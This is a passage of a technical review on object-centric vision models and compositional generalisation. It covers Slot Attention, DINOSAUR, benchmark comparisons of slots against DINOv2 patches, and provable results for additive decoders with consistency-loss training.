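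Rendering software supplies all this information automatically, which is why most of these experiments use rendered images. For photographs, people would have to label every relevant property, and there is no clear limit to how many there are. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) describes the early results for VAEs as not robust and instead studies models that divide a scene into objects.

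## Slot-based models

A slot-based model sorts an encoder's features into a small number of vectors, called slots, each meant to represent one object. A skateboard would then have its own vector whether it appeared beside a person or a cat. Researchers call such models object-centric.

### How Slot Attention divides an image

Most of these models use a method that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. An encoder first produces a feature vector for each location in the image. Slot Attention then works as follows:

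1. Draw a starting vector for each slot at random from a single learned distribution.
2. Score every slot against every location by taking the dot product of their vectors, after a learned linear transformation of each.
3. Divide each location among the slots with a softmax, so that its shares add up to 1.
4. For each slot, average the features of all locations, weighted by the slot's shares.
5. Feed this average into a small recurrent network that updates the slot, then return to step 2. Locatello and colleagues trained with three rounds.

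If *M<sub>ij</sub>* is the score of slot *j* at location *i*, and *v<sub>i</sub>* is the location's transformed feature vector, the share *a<sub>ij</sub>* and the average *u<sub>j</sub>* are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{M_{il}}}, \qquad u_j = \frac{\sum_i a_{ij}\, v_i}{\sum_i a_{ij}}$$

In Slot Attention, the sum over *l* runs over the slots, so a slot's weight on a location can increase only if the other slots' total weight on it decreases. In the usual form of attention, the sum runs over the locations, so every slot could concentrate on the same object.

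Suppose an image has one cat patch and one skateboard patch, and there are two slots. By chance, the first slot starts with a score of 1 for the cat and 0 for the skateboard, and the second slot has the reverse. The first slot then takes *e*/(*e* + 1), or 73%, of the cat patch and 27% of the skateboard patch. Its new average is mostly cat, so the next round amplifies the small random difference. The slot's score for the cat might rise to 3, which would give it 95% of that patch.

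All slots share the same weights, so any slot can represent any object, and an engineer can add slots after training. Locatello and colleagues trained a model on rendered scenes with up to six objects. When they increased the slots from 7 to 11, it still separated the objects well in scenes with up to ten. The training images had no outlines or labels. A decoder produced an image and a mask for each slot and blended the images according to the masks, and the model learned by reducing the difference between the result and the original image.

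### DINOSAUR reconstructs features instead of pixels

Locatello and colleagues expected their model to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022), Seitzer, Horn and colleagues found that the model divided COCO photographs into patterns unrelated to the objects. They suggest that matching colours reduces the reconstruction error quickly, so training does little to make the slots represent whole objects.

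Their model, DINOSAUR, reconstructs the patch features of a frozen DINO encoder. If *h* stands for these features and *y* for the decoder's output, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y - h \rVert^2$$

DINO features vary much less within an object than pixel values do. The face and back of a cat may differ in colour but have similar features, so one slot can reconstruct both efficiently.

The reconstruction target mattered more than the encoder. When the researchers kept the pretrained encoder but reconstructed pixels, the slots' masks turned into stripes. When they trained a ResNet encoder from scratch to reconstruct DINO's features, it separated objects about as well as the pretrained encoder.

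DINOSAUR correctly located at least one object in 67.2% of a set of COCO photographs, while the best earlier method in the comparison did so in 58.8%. The division into objects was still rough, with an average overlap of about 0.3 out of 1 between a labelled object and the best-fitting mask. Some slots covered several similar objects, and a fixed number of slots was often too many or too few for the scene.

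### Separate objects, shared properties

Suppose a training set shows people on skateboards and cats on sofas. If the skateboard's slot depends only on the skateboard's own pixels, its vector stays the same when a cat is riding it. A classifier that processes one slot at a time has then seen that input before, so training needs to cover each kind of object but not every pair. Slots also preserve which properties belong together. A red square beside a blue circle produces a separate vector for each object, whereas a plain sum of their color and shape features would be the same for a blue square beside a red circle.

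Slot Attention does not guarantee any of this. DINO is a transformer that exchanges information between all patches, so the skateboard's features may contain information about the cat before Slot Attention assigns patches to slots. A network that processes all the slots together can also learn that skateboards usually appear with people. And if the slots divide the image badly, one slot may represent both the skateboard and the cat.

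The argument is much weaker for a green apple, because the apple's colour and shape go into the same slot and nothing in Slot Attention keeps them separate there. The model still has to produce a usable vector for a combination that was not in its training data, and the encoders of disentangled models failed at this step.

### New colours and rotations of single objects

Montero, Bowers and Malhotra tested this harder case in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*. They removed pill shapes in half the colours from 3D Shapes and hearts in half the rotations from dSprites, then compared Slot Attention with the Wasserstein autoencoder from the disentanglement experiments. The last row of the table uses new images and a simplified model with a single slot.

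| Removed from training | Slot model, training error | Slot model, error on removed images | Autoencoder, training error | Autoencoder, error on removed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills in half of the colours | 1.6 | 9.8 | 18.7 | 180.3 |
| Hearts in half of the rotations | 1.5 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 14.2 |
| Four block shapes in half of the rotations | 1.1 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 10.6 |

Slot Attention clearly succeeded on the colour test, reconstructing the unseen pills with lower error than the autoencoder had on its own training images. It partly failed on the hearts, usually getting the shape and angle right but drawing the heart badly.

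Montero, Bowers and Malhotra suspected that the dip at the top of a heart, seen at a new angle, was a local pattern that no training image contained, so they made images of pentominoes, shapes built from five equal squares. Pentomino outlines consist of straight lines and right angles, so when one shape is missing a rotation in training, other shapes show the same local patterns at that angle. The single-slot model drew the missing rotations well. When three of the twelve shapes were entirely absent from training, it drew them with an error of 2.6, but the error rose to 6.4 when six were absent.

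These results favour slots less than they first appear to. The slot model drew everything better than the autoencoder, but in both rotation tests, both models' error roughly doubled on the removed images. The single-slot model also has no competition between slots, so its success must come from something else, such as separating the shape from the background.

Recognition did not improve in the same way. A classifier that used the single slot's features named the pentomino correctly in 97.7% of familiar cases but 49.9% of the cases removed from training. The error in predicting the rotation rose from 0.02 to 0.42, close to the autoencoder's 0.48. The features contained enough information to redraw the shape, but a classifier trained on familiar combinations could not use it reliably on new ones. Most of the tests used only one training run.

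### Questions about three synthetic worlds

Kapl and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using scenes with several objects, in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* They rendered images in the style of three existing datasets and controlled every property of every object.

| World | Properties | Possible objects | Share in the easy, medium and hard training sets |
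|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 8 shapes, 3 sizes, 8 materials | 192 | 80%, 40%, 20% |
| Super-CLEVR | 21 vehicles, 2 sizes, 2 materials, 8 colours, 4 textures | 2,688 | 10%, 5%, 1% |
| MOVi-C | 36 kinds of everyday object, 3 sizes | 108 | 80%, 40%, 20% |

In each world, 20% of the possible objects are reserved for testing. Super-CLEVR has smaller training shares because models trained with the original shares handled new combinations as well as familiar ones. Each scene contains three to six objects, drawn at random from those allowed. Each training set has 40,000 images with about 42 questions per image, and the answers are "yes", "no", a number or a property.

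DINOv2 represents an image as 256 patch vectors. The slot model, DINOSAURv2, condenses them into seven slots. A second network, the reader, receives the question along with either the patches or the slots and chooses an answer. Kapl and colleagues trained small readers with two layers and large ones with five.

The table shows accuracy on scenes made only of reserved objects. For comparison, it includes a large reader that received the question without an image and another that received the true properties of every object.

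| Training set | Small reader, DINOv2 | Small reader, slots | Large reader, DINOv2 | Large reader, slots | Question only | True properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 42.0 | 99.2 |
| CLEVRTex, medium | 58.8 | 71.2 | 70.3 | 73.3 | 41.8 | 97.5 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 41.4 | 76.2 |
| Super-CLEVR, easy | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 | 45.0 | 93.3 |
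| Super-CLEVR, medium | 57.0 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 60.8 | 44.9 | 91.6 |
| Super-CLEVR, hard | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 43.9 | 67.0 |
| MOVi-C, easy | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| MOVi-C, medium | 53.6 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 47.8 | 84.2 |
| MOVi-C, hard | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 48.0 | 78.8 |

With the small reader, slots changed accuracy by between -0.3 and +12.3 points. The large gains were all on CLEVRTex, and the largest gain elsewhere was 1.6 points. With the large reader, slots lowered accuracy by up to 3.5 points on the easy sets and raised it by at most 0.4 on the hard ones. Both models did poorly on the hard sets. On MOVi-C, both were only six points more accurate than a reader given no image.

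Part of the small reader's gain has little to do with new combinations. On CLEVRTex medium, slots also raised its accuracy on familiar objects by 6.3 points, about half the gain on new ones, probably because a two-layer network can use seven vectors more easily than 256. The large reader's results are better evidence that slots improve generalisation itself. On the same training set, slots lowered its accuracy on familiar objects by 3.5 points but raised it on new ones by 3.0.

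The number of slots also mattered. Kapl and colleagues chose seven, enough for six objects and a background. When they used eleven on CLEVRTex, the large reader reached 85.7%, 74.3% and 56.8% on the three training sets. It scored slightly higher than DINOv2 on the easy set and four points higher on the medium one, so the seven-slot version may have trailed DINOv2 on the easy set because it had too few slots.

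Kapl and colleagues repeated the comparison with SigLIP2, Google's image-text encoder. With the small reader, slots helped in every case, by 1.5 to 9.7 points. With the large reader, they made almost no difference on MOVi-C and scored 0.8 to 4.4 points lower on Super-CLEVR, including its hard set. Slots therefore do not consistently do better on hard sets when the reader is large.

MOVi-C's hard set probably tests unfamiliar kinds of object as well as new combinations. It allows about 22 training objects, but there are 36 kinds of object, so at least 14 kinds never appear in training, and some of the test objects probably belong to them. In a separate test on MOVi-C, unfamiliar backgrounds made almost no difference.

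### Smaller datasets and cheaper readers

Slots had a clearer advantage when training data were scarce. Kapl and colleagues trained readers on subsets of 1,024 to 32,768 images. On MOVi-C easy, the small reader did better with slots at every training-set size. The large reader did better with DINOv2 only when trained on the full set of 40,000 images.

It is unclear from the paper whether the slot models in this comparison also trained on the smaller subsets. If they used all 40,000 images, even without the questions, they had more data than the comparison suggests.

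Varied training objects helped more than additional images. Nearly all the models did at least as well when trained on 16,384 images from an easy set as when trained on the full medium set, which has more than twice as many images but half as many kinds of object. This agrees with the earlier experiments on coverage.

A reader also needs about four times as much computation per training step with DINOv2's patches as with seven slots. On Super-CLEVR easy, the large reader with DINOv2 needed 1.5 times the computation to match the best result with slots, and finished 3.5 points ahead after using three times as much. On the hard set, it did not catch up even with three times the computation. These figures cover only the reader and exclude the computation used to train the slot model, which also has to run DINOv2 on every image before it can form slots.

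### Errors that better vision would not fix

The reader given the true properties did not have to interpret images, yet its accuracy on CLEVRTex hard fell from 99.6% on familiar objects to 76.2% on new ones. This 23-point drop would remain even with a perfect vision model that supplied the same list of properties.

The reader has probably learned shortcuts between properties, such as using the material as evidence about the shape. CLEVRTex hard allows about 38 kinds of object in training, so each of the eight shapes appears in only about five of its 24 combinations of size and material. Training still rewards such shortcuts when the network is bigger. In a separate test on CLEVRTex, readers with 10 or 15 layers were no more accurate on new combinations than a five-layer reader, whether they used patches or slots.

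This also limits what the experiment can show about slots. A poor result on the hard sets may come from the features or from how the reader combines them, and the two representations can look equally good because the reader fails with both.

### Extra training for the slot models

In this comparison, the slot models trained on the rendered worlds, but DINOv2 stayed frozen and never did. For each training set, Kapl and colleagues trained a slot model for 300,000 steps with 128 images per step, or about 960 passes through 40,000 images. The slots could therefore have adapted to that world's shapes and materials before the reader received its first question.

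The experiment included two controls for the number of vectors. One used a layer of ordinary attention, trained together with the reader, to reduce DINOv2's patches to seven vectors. The other grouped the patches by k-means clustering, which needs no training. On CLEVRTex medium, the large reader reached 73.3% with slots, 67.9% with the attention layer and 49.0% with seven clusters, so the small number of vectors alone does not explain the result.

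Neither control received the same additional training on images. A fair test would train another model to reconstruct DINOv2's features for just as long, but without competition between slots. Kapl and colleagues tried this by replacing Slot Attention with ordinary attention. They report that it worked less well, but they give no scores and say it may have needed more tuning. The results therefore only partly separate the benefit of slots from the benefit of additional training on each world's images.

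The experiment also does not test whether slots help a model recognise an object in an unusual pairing, such as a toaster beside a giraffe, which is where slots hold the most promise. Each test combination consists of properties of a single object, such as a small teapot in blue denim. The program picks the objects in a scene at random, so the reader cannot learn to expect one object from the presence of another.

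### Slots on real photographs

Studies of photographs have mostly found that slots discard useful information. In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained slot models on the same image collections they used for captioning and question answering. They then fine-tuned a language model to use either the slots or DINOv2's original patches.

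| Image representation | Caption score (CIDEr) | Accuracy on questions (GQA) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patches | 104.1 | 49.3% |
| 7 slots | 99.3 | 47.5% |
| 35 slots | 99.2 | 48.1% |
| 28 slots for parts of objects | 100.2 | 48.6% |

CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people. The slots for parts come from a model that first finds objects and then divides each one into parts. This model did better than the other slot models but worse than the patches. Here, too, only the slot models were trained further on the image collections, so such training does not always give slots an advantage.

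How much accuracy slot models lose depends on the task. In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) connected slot models to pretrained language models. With the larger language model, DINOv2 answered 61.8% of GQA's questions correctly and the best slot model answered 58.3%. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present in a photograph, the scores were 83.3% and 82.7%. The slot models used seven vectors and DINOv2 used 196, so the slot models kept most of the useful information while giving the language model much less to process. Singh et al. also found that how well a model separated objects was a poor predictor of how well it answered questions.

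More slots do not necessarily recover the missing information. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of slots in one model from 7 to 64 and then 144. Its POPE score went from 82.3% to 83.7% and then 83.2%, while DINOv2's patches scored 86.8%. The gap between patches and slots was much larger on tests where the language model had to locate an object from a description. On one, accuracy was 67.4% with patches and 45.1% with seven slots.

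To find the cause, Dev and colleagues kept this model's masks but replaced each slot with the average of DINOv2's features inside its mask. A linear probe then identified 61.2% of the objects, up from 49.1% with the original slots. They conclude that Slot Attention loses information when it forms the slots. But the evidence is mixed, because the same replacement made almost no difference to DINOSAURv2 (62.8% in both cases). The model that improved has a fine-tuned encoder, so fine-tuning may have damaged its features before they reached the slots.

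None of these three studies sorted its test images by how often the objects in them appear together. Slots could be less accurate than patches on average and still lose less accuracy on rare combinations of objects.

### Cutting objects out before encoding

An encoder cannot mix an object with its surroundings if it receives only the object's pixels. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested isolating objects in this way on images with misleading backgrounds. Their program makes a mask for each object, replaces everything outside the mask with grey, crops the image and passes it to CLIP. The program then has to select which of the cropped objects to label.

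The study took masks from either FT-DINOSAUR, a slot model with a fine-tuned encoder, or HQES, a segmentation model. It also compared two ways of choosing the object. One picks the crop with the lowest uncertainty across an ensemble of five CLIP models. The other picks the crop for which CLIP gives the correct label the highest probability, so it requires the correct label in advance.

| Test | CLIP, whole image | Slot masks, least uncertain | Slot masks, chosen with the true label | HQES masks, least uncertain | HQES masks, chosen with the true label |
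|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6 | 83.8 | 92.1 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| ImageNet-9, mixed backgrounds | 91.9 | 84.0 | 93.8 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
| ImageNet-D, backgrounds | 17.6 | 52.4 | 57.7 | 60.4 | 68.0 |
| UrbanCars | 87.2 | 95.2 | 98.4 | 95.2 | 100.0 |

For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the table gives the accuracy on the worst combination of object and background. With the usable rule, masks raised accuracy a lot on ImageNet-D and somewhat on UrbanCars, but lowered it on ImageNet-9. The near-perfect scores in the last column all come from a rule that uses the true label. Rubinstein and colleagues present that rule as a way to measure the quality of the masks, not as a practical method. It may also overstate their quality, because choosing among many crops may turn up one that CLIP labels correctly by luck.

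HQES's masks were at least as good as the slot model's in every column. This compares only the masks, since CLIP encoded the pixels in both cases and never received the slot vectors. HQES also had the advantage of training on images in which people had outlined the objects.

Most of these test sets contain edited or generated pictures, but CounterAnimals uses photographs of animals from the nature website iNaturalist. It compares common surroundings, such as a polar bear on snow, with less common ones, such as a polar bear on dirt. CLIP was 15.0 points less accurate in the less common surroundings. HQES masks reduced this difference to 8.8 points with the usable rule and 8.5 with the true label, while slot masks reduced it only to 13.1 and 12.7. Rubinstein and colleagues infer that the animals in unusual surroundings may be harder to recognise for reasons other than the background.

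## Learning a decoder and inverting it

Most of the models described so far recognise objects by passing an image through an encoder once. Another approach is to learn a decoder that generates an image from a description of a scene, then recognise the objects in a new image by finding the description that reproduces it. Autoencoders already contain such a decoder, but in disentangled autoencoders both the encoder and the decoder often failed on new combinations. Since 2023, several theoretical papers have identified assumptions that would guarantee success on these combinations, and shown how a reliable decoder could correct the encoder.

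### Why a guarantee needs assumptions

Suppose every image shows a triangle on the left and a circle on the right, each at one of ten heights. The training images include only pairs of heights that differ by at most one step, which is 28 of the 100 possible pairs. Each object appears at every height, but no training image shows the triangle at height 9 and the circle at height 2.

Two programs could have drawn these training images. The first draws each object at its input height. The second does the same when the two heights differ by at most one step, but swaps them otherwise. No number of training images can distinguish the programs, because both draw every training pair identically, but they draw the other 72 pairs differently. They also imply different input heights for a new image. If it shows a triangle at 9 beside a circle at 2, the input was (9, 2) under the first program and (2,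 9) under the second.

The swapping program is far-fetched, but only an assumption about how images arise can exclude it. Researchers therefore assume that the true generator, the process that turns properties into images, belongs to a limited class. Any two generators in the class that agree on the training combinations must agree on all the others:

$$f^1(z) = f^2(z) \text{ for all } z \in \mathcal{Z}_{\text{train}} \;\Rightarrow\; f^1(z) = f^2(z) \text{ for all } z \in \mathcal{Z}_{\text{new}}$$

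Here *z* lists the properties of every object in the scene, and the new combinations use only object states that occurred somewhere in training. Researchers call this identifiability on unseen combinations. The full definition allows harmless differences, such as storing the objects in a different order or measuring height on a different scale.

### Additive decoders

The simplest class that works is the additive one. An additive decoder renders each slot (the vector for one object) as a separate image and adds the images together:

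$$\hat f(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \varphi_k(z_k)$$

In the example, the decoder needs one rendering of the triangle for each height and one of the circle. The training images determine the sum for every pair, by the same kind of cancellation that gave the features of the green circle. Writing (9, 8) for the image with the triangle at 9 and the circle at 8,

$$(9,2) = (9,8) - (7,8) + (7,6) - (5,6) + (5,4) - (3,4) + (3,2)$$

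All seven images on the right are in the training set, and their terms cancel except those for the triangle at 9 and the circle at 2. An additive decoder that fits the training images must therefore render the new pair correctly.

Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, turn this idea into three theorems about autoencoders.

| Theorem | Conditions | Conclusion |
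|---|---|---|
| 1 | At any moment, each pixel depends on at most one object, both in the true images and in the decoder's. The pixels of an object share information, so it does not split into unrelated parts. The training set is convex and includes every state of each object. The autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly. | On training images, each slot describes exactly one object |
| 2 | The slots are correct on training images, each true pixel depends on at most one object, and the decoder is additive | The decoder draws every combination correctly |
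| 3 | The conditions of theorem 1 hold, the decoder is additive, and the encoder correctly reads every new combination that the decoder draws | The whole autoencoder handles every combination |

All three theorems also assume that the generator is smooth and that different scenes never produce the same image. A training set is "convex" if it contains every scene between any two of its scenes. A band of similar heights is convex if height varies continuously. Object categories are not, because nothing is halfway between a cat and a sofa, so the theorems apply more directly to positions and sizes than to categories.

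At about the same time, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result about decoders in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*. Their training set can have almost any shape, but the rendering of each object has to be sufficiently nonlinear. They also point out that the theory covers decoders that multiply images, if the designer knows that they do, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. For example, the blurred dots that Liang and colleagues used to study disentangled codes are each a vertical stripe multiplied by a horizontal one.

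### Recombining slots to train the encoder

Theorem 2 concerns only the decoder. The encoder was trained only on images in which the two objects are at about the same height, so its training doesn't determine what heights it outputs for a triangle at height 9 beside a circle at height 2. It might output about 5 for both. The decoder would then draw both objects in the middle of the image, even though it could have drawn them correctly from the right heights.

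Wiedemer and colleagues correct the encoder with a consistency loss, which uses the decoder to produce the missing training images:

1. Encode two training images, for example one with both objects at 9 and one with both at 2.
2. Make a new code by taking each slot at random from one of the two images, such as the triangle from the first and the circle from the second.
3. Decode the new code into an image.
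4. Encode that image and compare the result with the code from step 2.

If *ĝ* is the encoder, *f̂* the decoder and *z′* a recombined code, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}_{z'} \left\lVert \hat g(\hat f(z')) - z' \right\rVert^2$$

The encoder may return the slots in a different order, so the program finds the best match between the two sets before it compares them.

This procedure resembles copy-paste augmentation, but the two have different requirements. Copy-paste needs an outline of each object, whereas the consistency loss needs slots that already separate the objects and a decoder that renders new combinations correctly. If the decoder renders them incorrectly, the encoder trains on incorrect images. Random mixing can also produce impossible scenes. Wiedemer and colleagues give the example of a code with two backgrounds.

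### Tests on two sprites

To test the theorems, Wiedemer and colleagues generated 100,000 small training images, each with two shapes, triangles or squares, on a black background. The shapes varied in position, size and colour, but the two in each image were similar in every property except for a horizontal offset that separated them. They also removed all images with overlapping shapes.

They tested the decoder separately by giving it correct slots for new combinations of objects. They took each object's slot from a familiar image that showed the object in the same state. The additive decoder drew the new combinations well from these slots, but the full autoencoder did not reconstruct the combinations until training included the consistency loss.

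The researchers then modified Slot Attention, the standard method for dividing an image into slots. In the table, the properties score measures how well a regression predicts each object's true properties from its slot, and the reconstruction score measures how closely the output matches the image. Both are *R*² values. On familiar combinations, every version scored 0.99 on both.

| Version of Slot Attention | Properties, new combinations | Reconstruction, new combinations |
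|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder and consistency loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with fixed starting slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

An additive decoder alone made almost no difference because the encoder still represented the new images incorrectly. The consistency loss helped the encoder, but Slot Attention normally starts from random slots, which makes it harder to recover a particular code. Fixing the starting slots raised the reconstruction score from 0.79 to 0.92.

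The table does not include a model with the consistency loss and the standard decoder, so it does not show how much additivity contributed to the final scores. Wiedemer and colleagues also kept only the training runs in which the model separated the objects in familiar images. This is appropriate for testing the theorem, which assumes that the model separates them, but an engineer would also have to deal with the runs that failed.

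### How occlusion breaks additivity

Additive decoders cannot draw one object in front of another. If a red square covers part of a blue circle, the shared pixels should be red, but an additive decoder adds the two colours and produces magenta. To leave those pixels red, it would have to omit the covered part of the circle. That part depends on the square's position, but an additive decoder renders the circle without using the square's slot.

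Slot Attention's standard decoder handles overlapping objects with its masks. A softmax normalizes the slots' mask scores at each pixel, so a high score for the square can remove the circle there. But this makes each slot's contribution depend on all the others, so the decoder is no longer additive. To make it additive, Wiedemer and colleagues replaced the softmax with a separate mask for each slot. This was enough only because their shapes never overlapped.

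*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a guarantee is still possible with occlusion if the designer knows how the objects combine, for example that one sprite always covers the other. The training images must then also show every part of the rear sprite at least once for each of its states, with the front sprite in different places. A training set in which the two sprites are always in similar positions fails because the front sprite always hides much of the rear one.

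That theorem covers only decoders that receive the true properties of each sprite. A decoder also needs the right structure. In the same study, an ordinary network given the true properties reconstructed its training images but failed on new pairs, as the decoders in the disentanglement experiments had.

### Generators with limited interactions

Objects also affect each other's appearance without hiding each other, as when a cylinder is reflected in a shiny cube. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, extend the theory to some of these cases. They assume that parts of different objects interact in simpler ways than parts of the same object, and allow generators of the form

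$$f(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(z_k) + \sum_{|\alpha| \le n} c_\alpha z^\alpha$$

The first sum is an additive decoder. The second sum adds products of properties from different objects, such as the triangle's height times the circle's height, each multiplied by a fixed image *c<sub>α</sub>*. The highest degree allowed for these products is *n*. When *n* is 1, no products remain and the generator is additive.

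When *n* is 2, the brightness of a pixel in the example could be *a*(*z*₁) + *b*(*z*₂) + *cz*₁*z*₂, where *z*₁ is the triangle's height and *z*₂ the circle's. As the triangle rises, the brightness changes at the rate

$$a'(z_1) + c\,z_2$$

For any given triangle height, this rate is a linear function of the circle's height. Two points determine a line, so training images with the circle slightly above and slightly below the triangle are enough to fix the rate at every other circle height. In practice, a small error in the estimated slope would cause an error in the rate that grows with distance from the training images.

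The proof covers *n* up to 2, and the researchers conjecture that the result also holds for higher *n*. The proof requires that the model separates the objects in the training images, that the training combinations fill a region rather than a set of isolated points, and that the decoder keeps its limited form on new combinations.

Imposing this form exactly is impractical for large networks, so *Interaction Asymmetry* proposes an approximation. The decoder is a transformer in which each pixel draws information from the slots according to attention weights that add up to 1. A penalty multiplies the weights of each pair of slots. For a pixel that divides its attention equally between two slots, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.09, and it is zero if the pixel uses only one slot. The paper's experiments tested how well the model separated objects but did not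 test how it handled new combinations.

### Why encoders are harder to constrain

*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026) uses this class of generators to compare two ways of recognising a scene. It calls a method generative if it inverts a learned decoder to obtain its representation, and non-generative if it relies on an encoder that was not built to invert one. By this definition, an ordinary autoencoder is non-generative on new combinations, because its encoder has learned to invert the decoder only on the training images.

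For a decoder, the constraint is simple. In the additive case, all second derivatives that involve two different slots must be zero:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \hat f}{\partial z_k\, \partial z_l} = 0 \quad \text{for } k \neq l$$

In the example, moving the triangle must not affect how the image changes with the circle's height. A program can check this for the heights (9, 2) by giving them to the decoder. It does not need a photograph or drawing of that scene, so it can enforce the constraint on combinations that never occurred in training. An engineer can also build the constraint into the network by having it render each slot separately.

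An encoder takes images as input, and real scenes fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel patterns. Brady and colleagues prove that when the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of properties, the derivatives of a correct encoder at any one image are almost unrestricted. For nearly any choice of first derivatives and every choice of second derivatives, some generator in the allowed class has an inverse with exactly those values. With ten properties, 1,000 pixel values are enough, and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528. The rule that certain derivatives of the decoder must be zero therefore has no general equivalent for the encoder.

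Some structure remains, but only for changes that lead from one real scene to another, such as when the triangle rises slightly. Imposing this structure requires identifying the pixel changes involved. A program can use the data to estimate them near the training images, but not near a triangle at 9 and a circle at 2, because it has no images of such scenes.

The researchers also considered whether a suitable architecture could restrict the encoder. Their argument is easiest to follow with two properties and two pixels. One additive generator sets *x*₁ = *z*₁ + *z*₂² and *x*₂ = *z*₂, and another sets *x*₁ = -*z*₁ - *z*₂² and *x*₂ = -*z*₂. The correct encoders are

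$$(x_1 - x_2^2,\; x_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (-x_1 - x_2^2,\; -x_2)$$

Their sum is (-2*x*₂², 0), which doesn't depend on *x*₁ and cannot recover the properties of any scene. More sums of this kind can produce every polynomial, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function. A family of encoders that contains all the correct ones and their sums is therefore hardly restricted.

This result depends on the assumption about addition, which holds for classifiers on fixed features and for infinitely wide networks, but generally not for networks of a fixed size. The proof needs further assumptions for images with more pixels than properties.

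### Inversion by search and by replay

A decoder that draws new combinations correctly helps with recognition only if a program can find the code that produces a given image. Brady and colleagues use two methods to find it.

Gradient-based search works on one image at a time. It looks for the code whose decoded image is closest to the image *x*:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \left\lVert x - \hat f(z) \right\rVert^2$$

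The search starts from the encoder's output. If the encoder outputs position 5 for both a triangle at 9 and a circle at 2, the decoder draws both shapes at 5, and the program adjusts the code in small steps to reduce the difference from the real image. A poor starting point can make the search slow or leave it stuck. For instance, if the drawn triangle does not overlap the real one, moving it slightly may not reduce the error.

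Generative replay uses the consistency loss to train the encoder on recombined scenes in advance, so that the encoder can process a new image in a single pass.

### Results on rendered animals

The experiments use PUG, a set of realistic computer-rendered images. Brady and colleagues chose a subset of 43,520 images of animals from 32 categories, with five colours or textures and ten backgrounds. They divided it in three ways.

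| Test | New combinations | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUG-Background | Animal and background | 11,520 | 32,000 |
| PUG-Texture | Animal and texture | 27,520 | 16,000 |
| PUG-Object | Two animals | 21,760 | 21,760 |

Each model encodes an image as three slots of 64 numbers each, and a linear classifier predicts the animals and the background from the slots. Accuracy was about 99.8% on familiar combinations.

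On new combinations of animal and background, encoders trained from scratch did poorly. Replay improved accuracy a great deal for every image encoder tested, and search improved it further. One comparison on this test also varied the decoder:

| Model | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder with limited interactions, with replay | 99.9% | 83.4% |
| More flexible decoder, with replay | 99.8% | 78.5% |
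| Encoder only, Slot Attention | 99.8% | Below 1% |
| Encoder only, transformer | 100.0% | Below 1% |

The encoders that scored below 1% may still have recognised some animals and backgrounds. The scores are so low that an image probably counted as correct only if every label was right, so one wrong animal or background would have been enough to fail. The encoders may also have used the background as evidence about the animal, much as colour may have misled the digit classifiers in the smallest grid.

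The limit on interactions seems to matter less than the theory suggests. Removing it lowered performance by about five points, while the difference between either decoder and the encoder-only models was more than 75. Dividing the code into slots may matter more. A separate test used a model with a single vector for the whole scene and an ordinary convolutional decoder. Before search, it did about as well on new combinations as the slot model, but search improved it much less.

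Replay also trained the encoder on animals against unfamiliar backgrounds, and the encoder-only models received no such training. It ran for 15,000 steps with 64 recombined scenes each, or 960,000 generated examples in total, and required no new photographs or labels. After replay, the encoder works without the decoder, so the result doesn't show that an encoder must use a decoder whenever it recognises a scene. A useful comparison would be an encoder trained on animals cut out and pasted onto other backgrounds, which would supply similar combinations without a learned decoder.

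Replay could not help with new combinations of animal and texture, because an animal and its texture share a slot. Exchanging slots between images therefore never puts a familiar texture on a different animal. The green apple poses the same problem. Search can change the contents of a slot, and it improved accuracy on this test for every encoder. However, Brady and colleagues added a term to the search that favours codes the classifier can label confidently, so the gain does not come only from matching the image.

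For new pairs of animals, all the encoders were almost perfect without either method, including those trained from scratch. Brady and colleagues attribute this to the animals never overlapping, which means that each pixel depends on only one animal and the constraint on the encoder is simpler. High coverage may also have helped, since half of the images were available for training and each animal probably appeared with many others. This result is hard to reconcile with the large typicality gaps on generated scenes of everyday objects, unless the difference lies in COCO's strong associations between objects.

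### Cost, realism and pretraining

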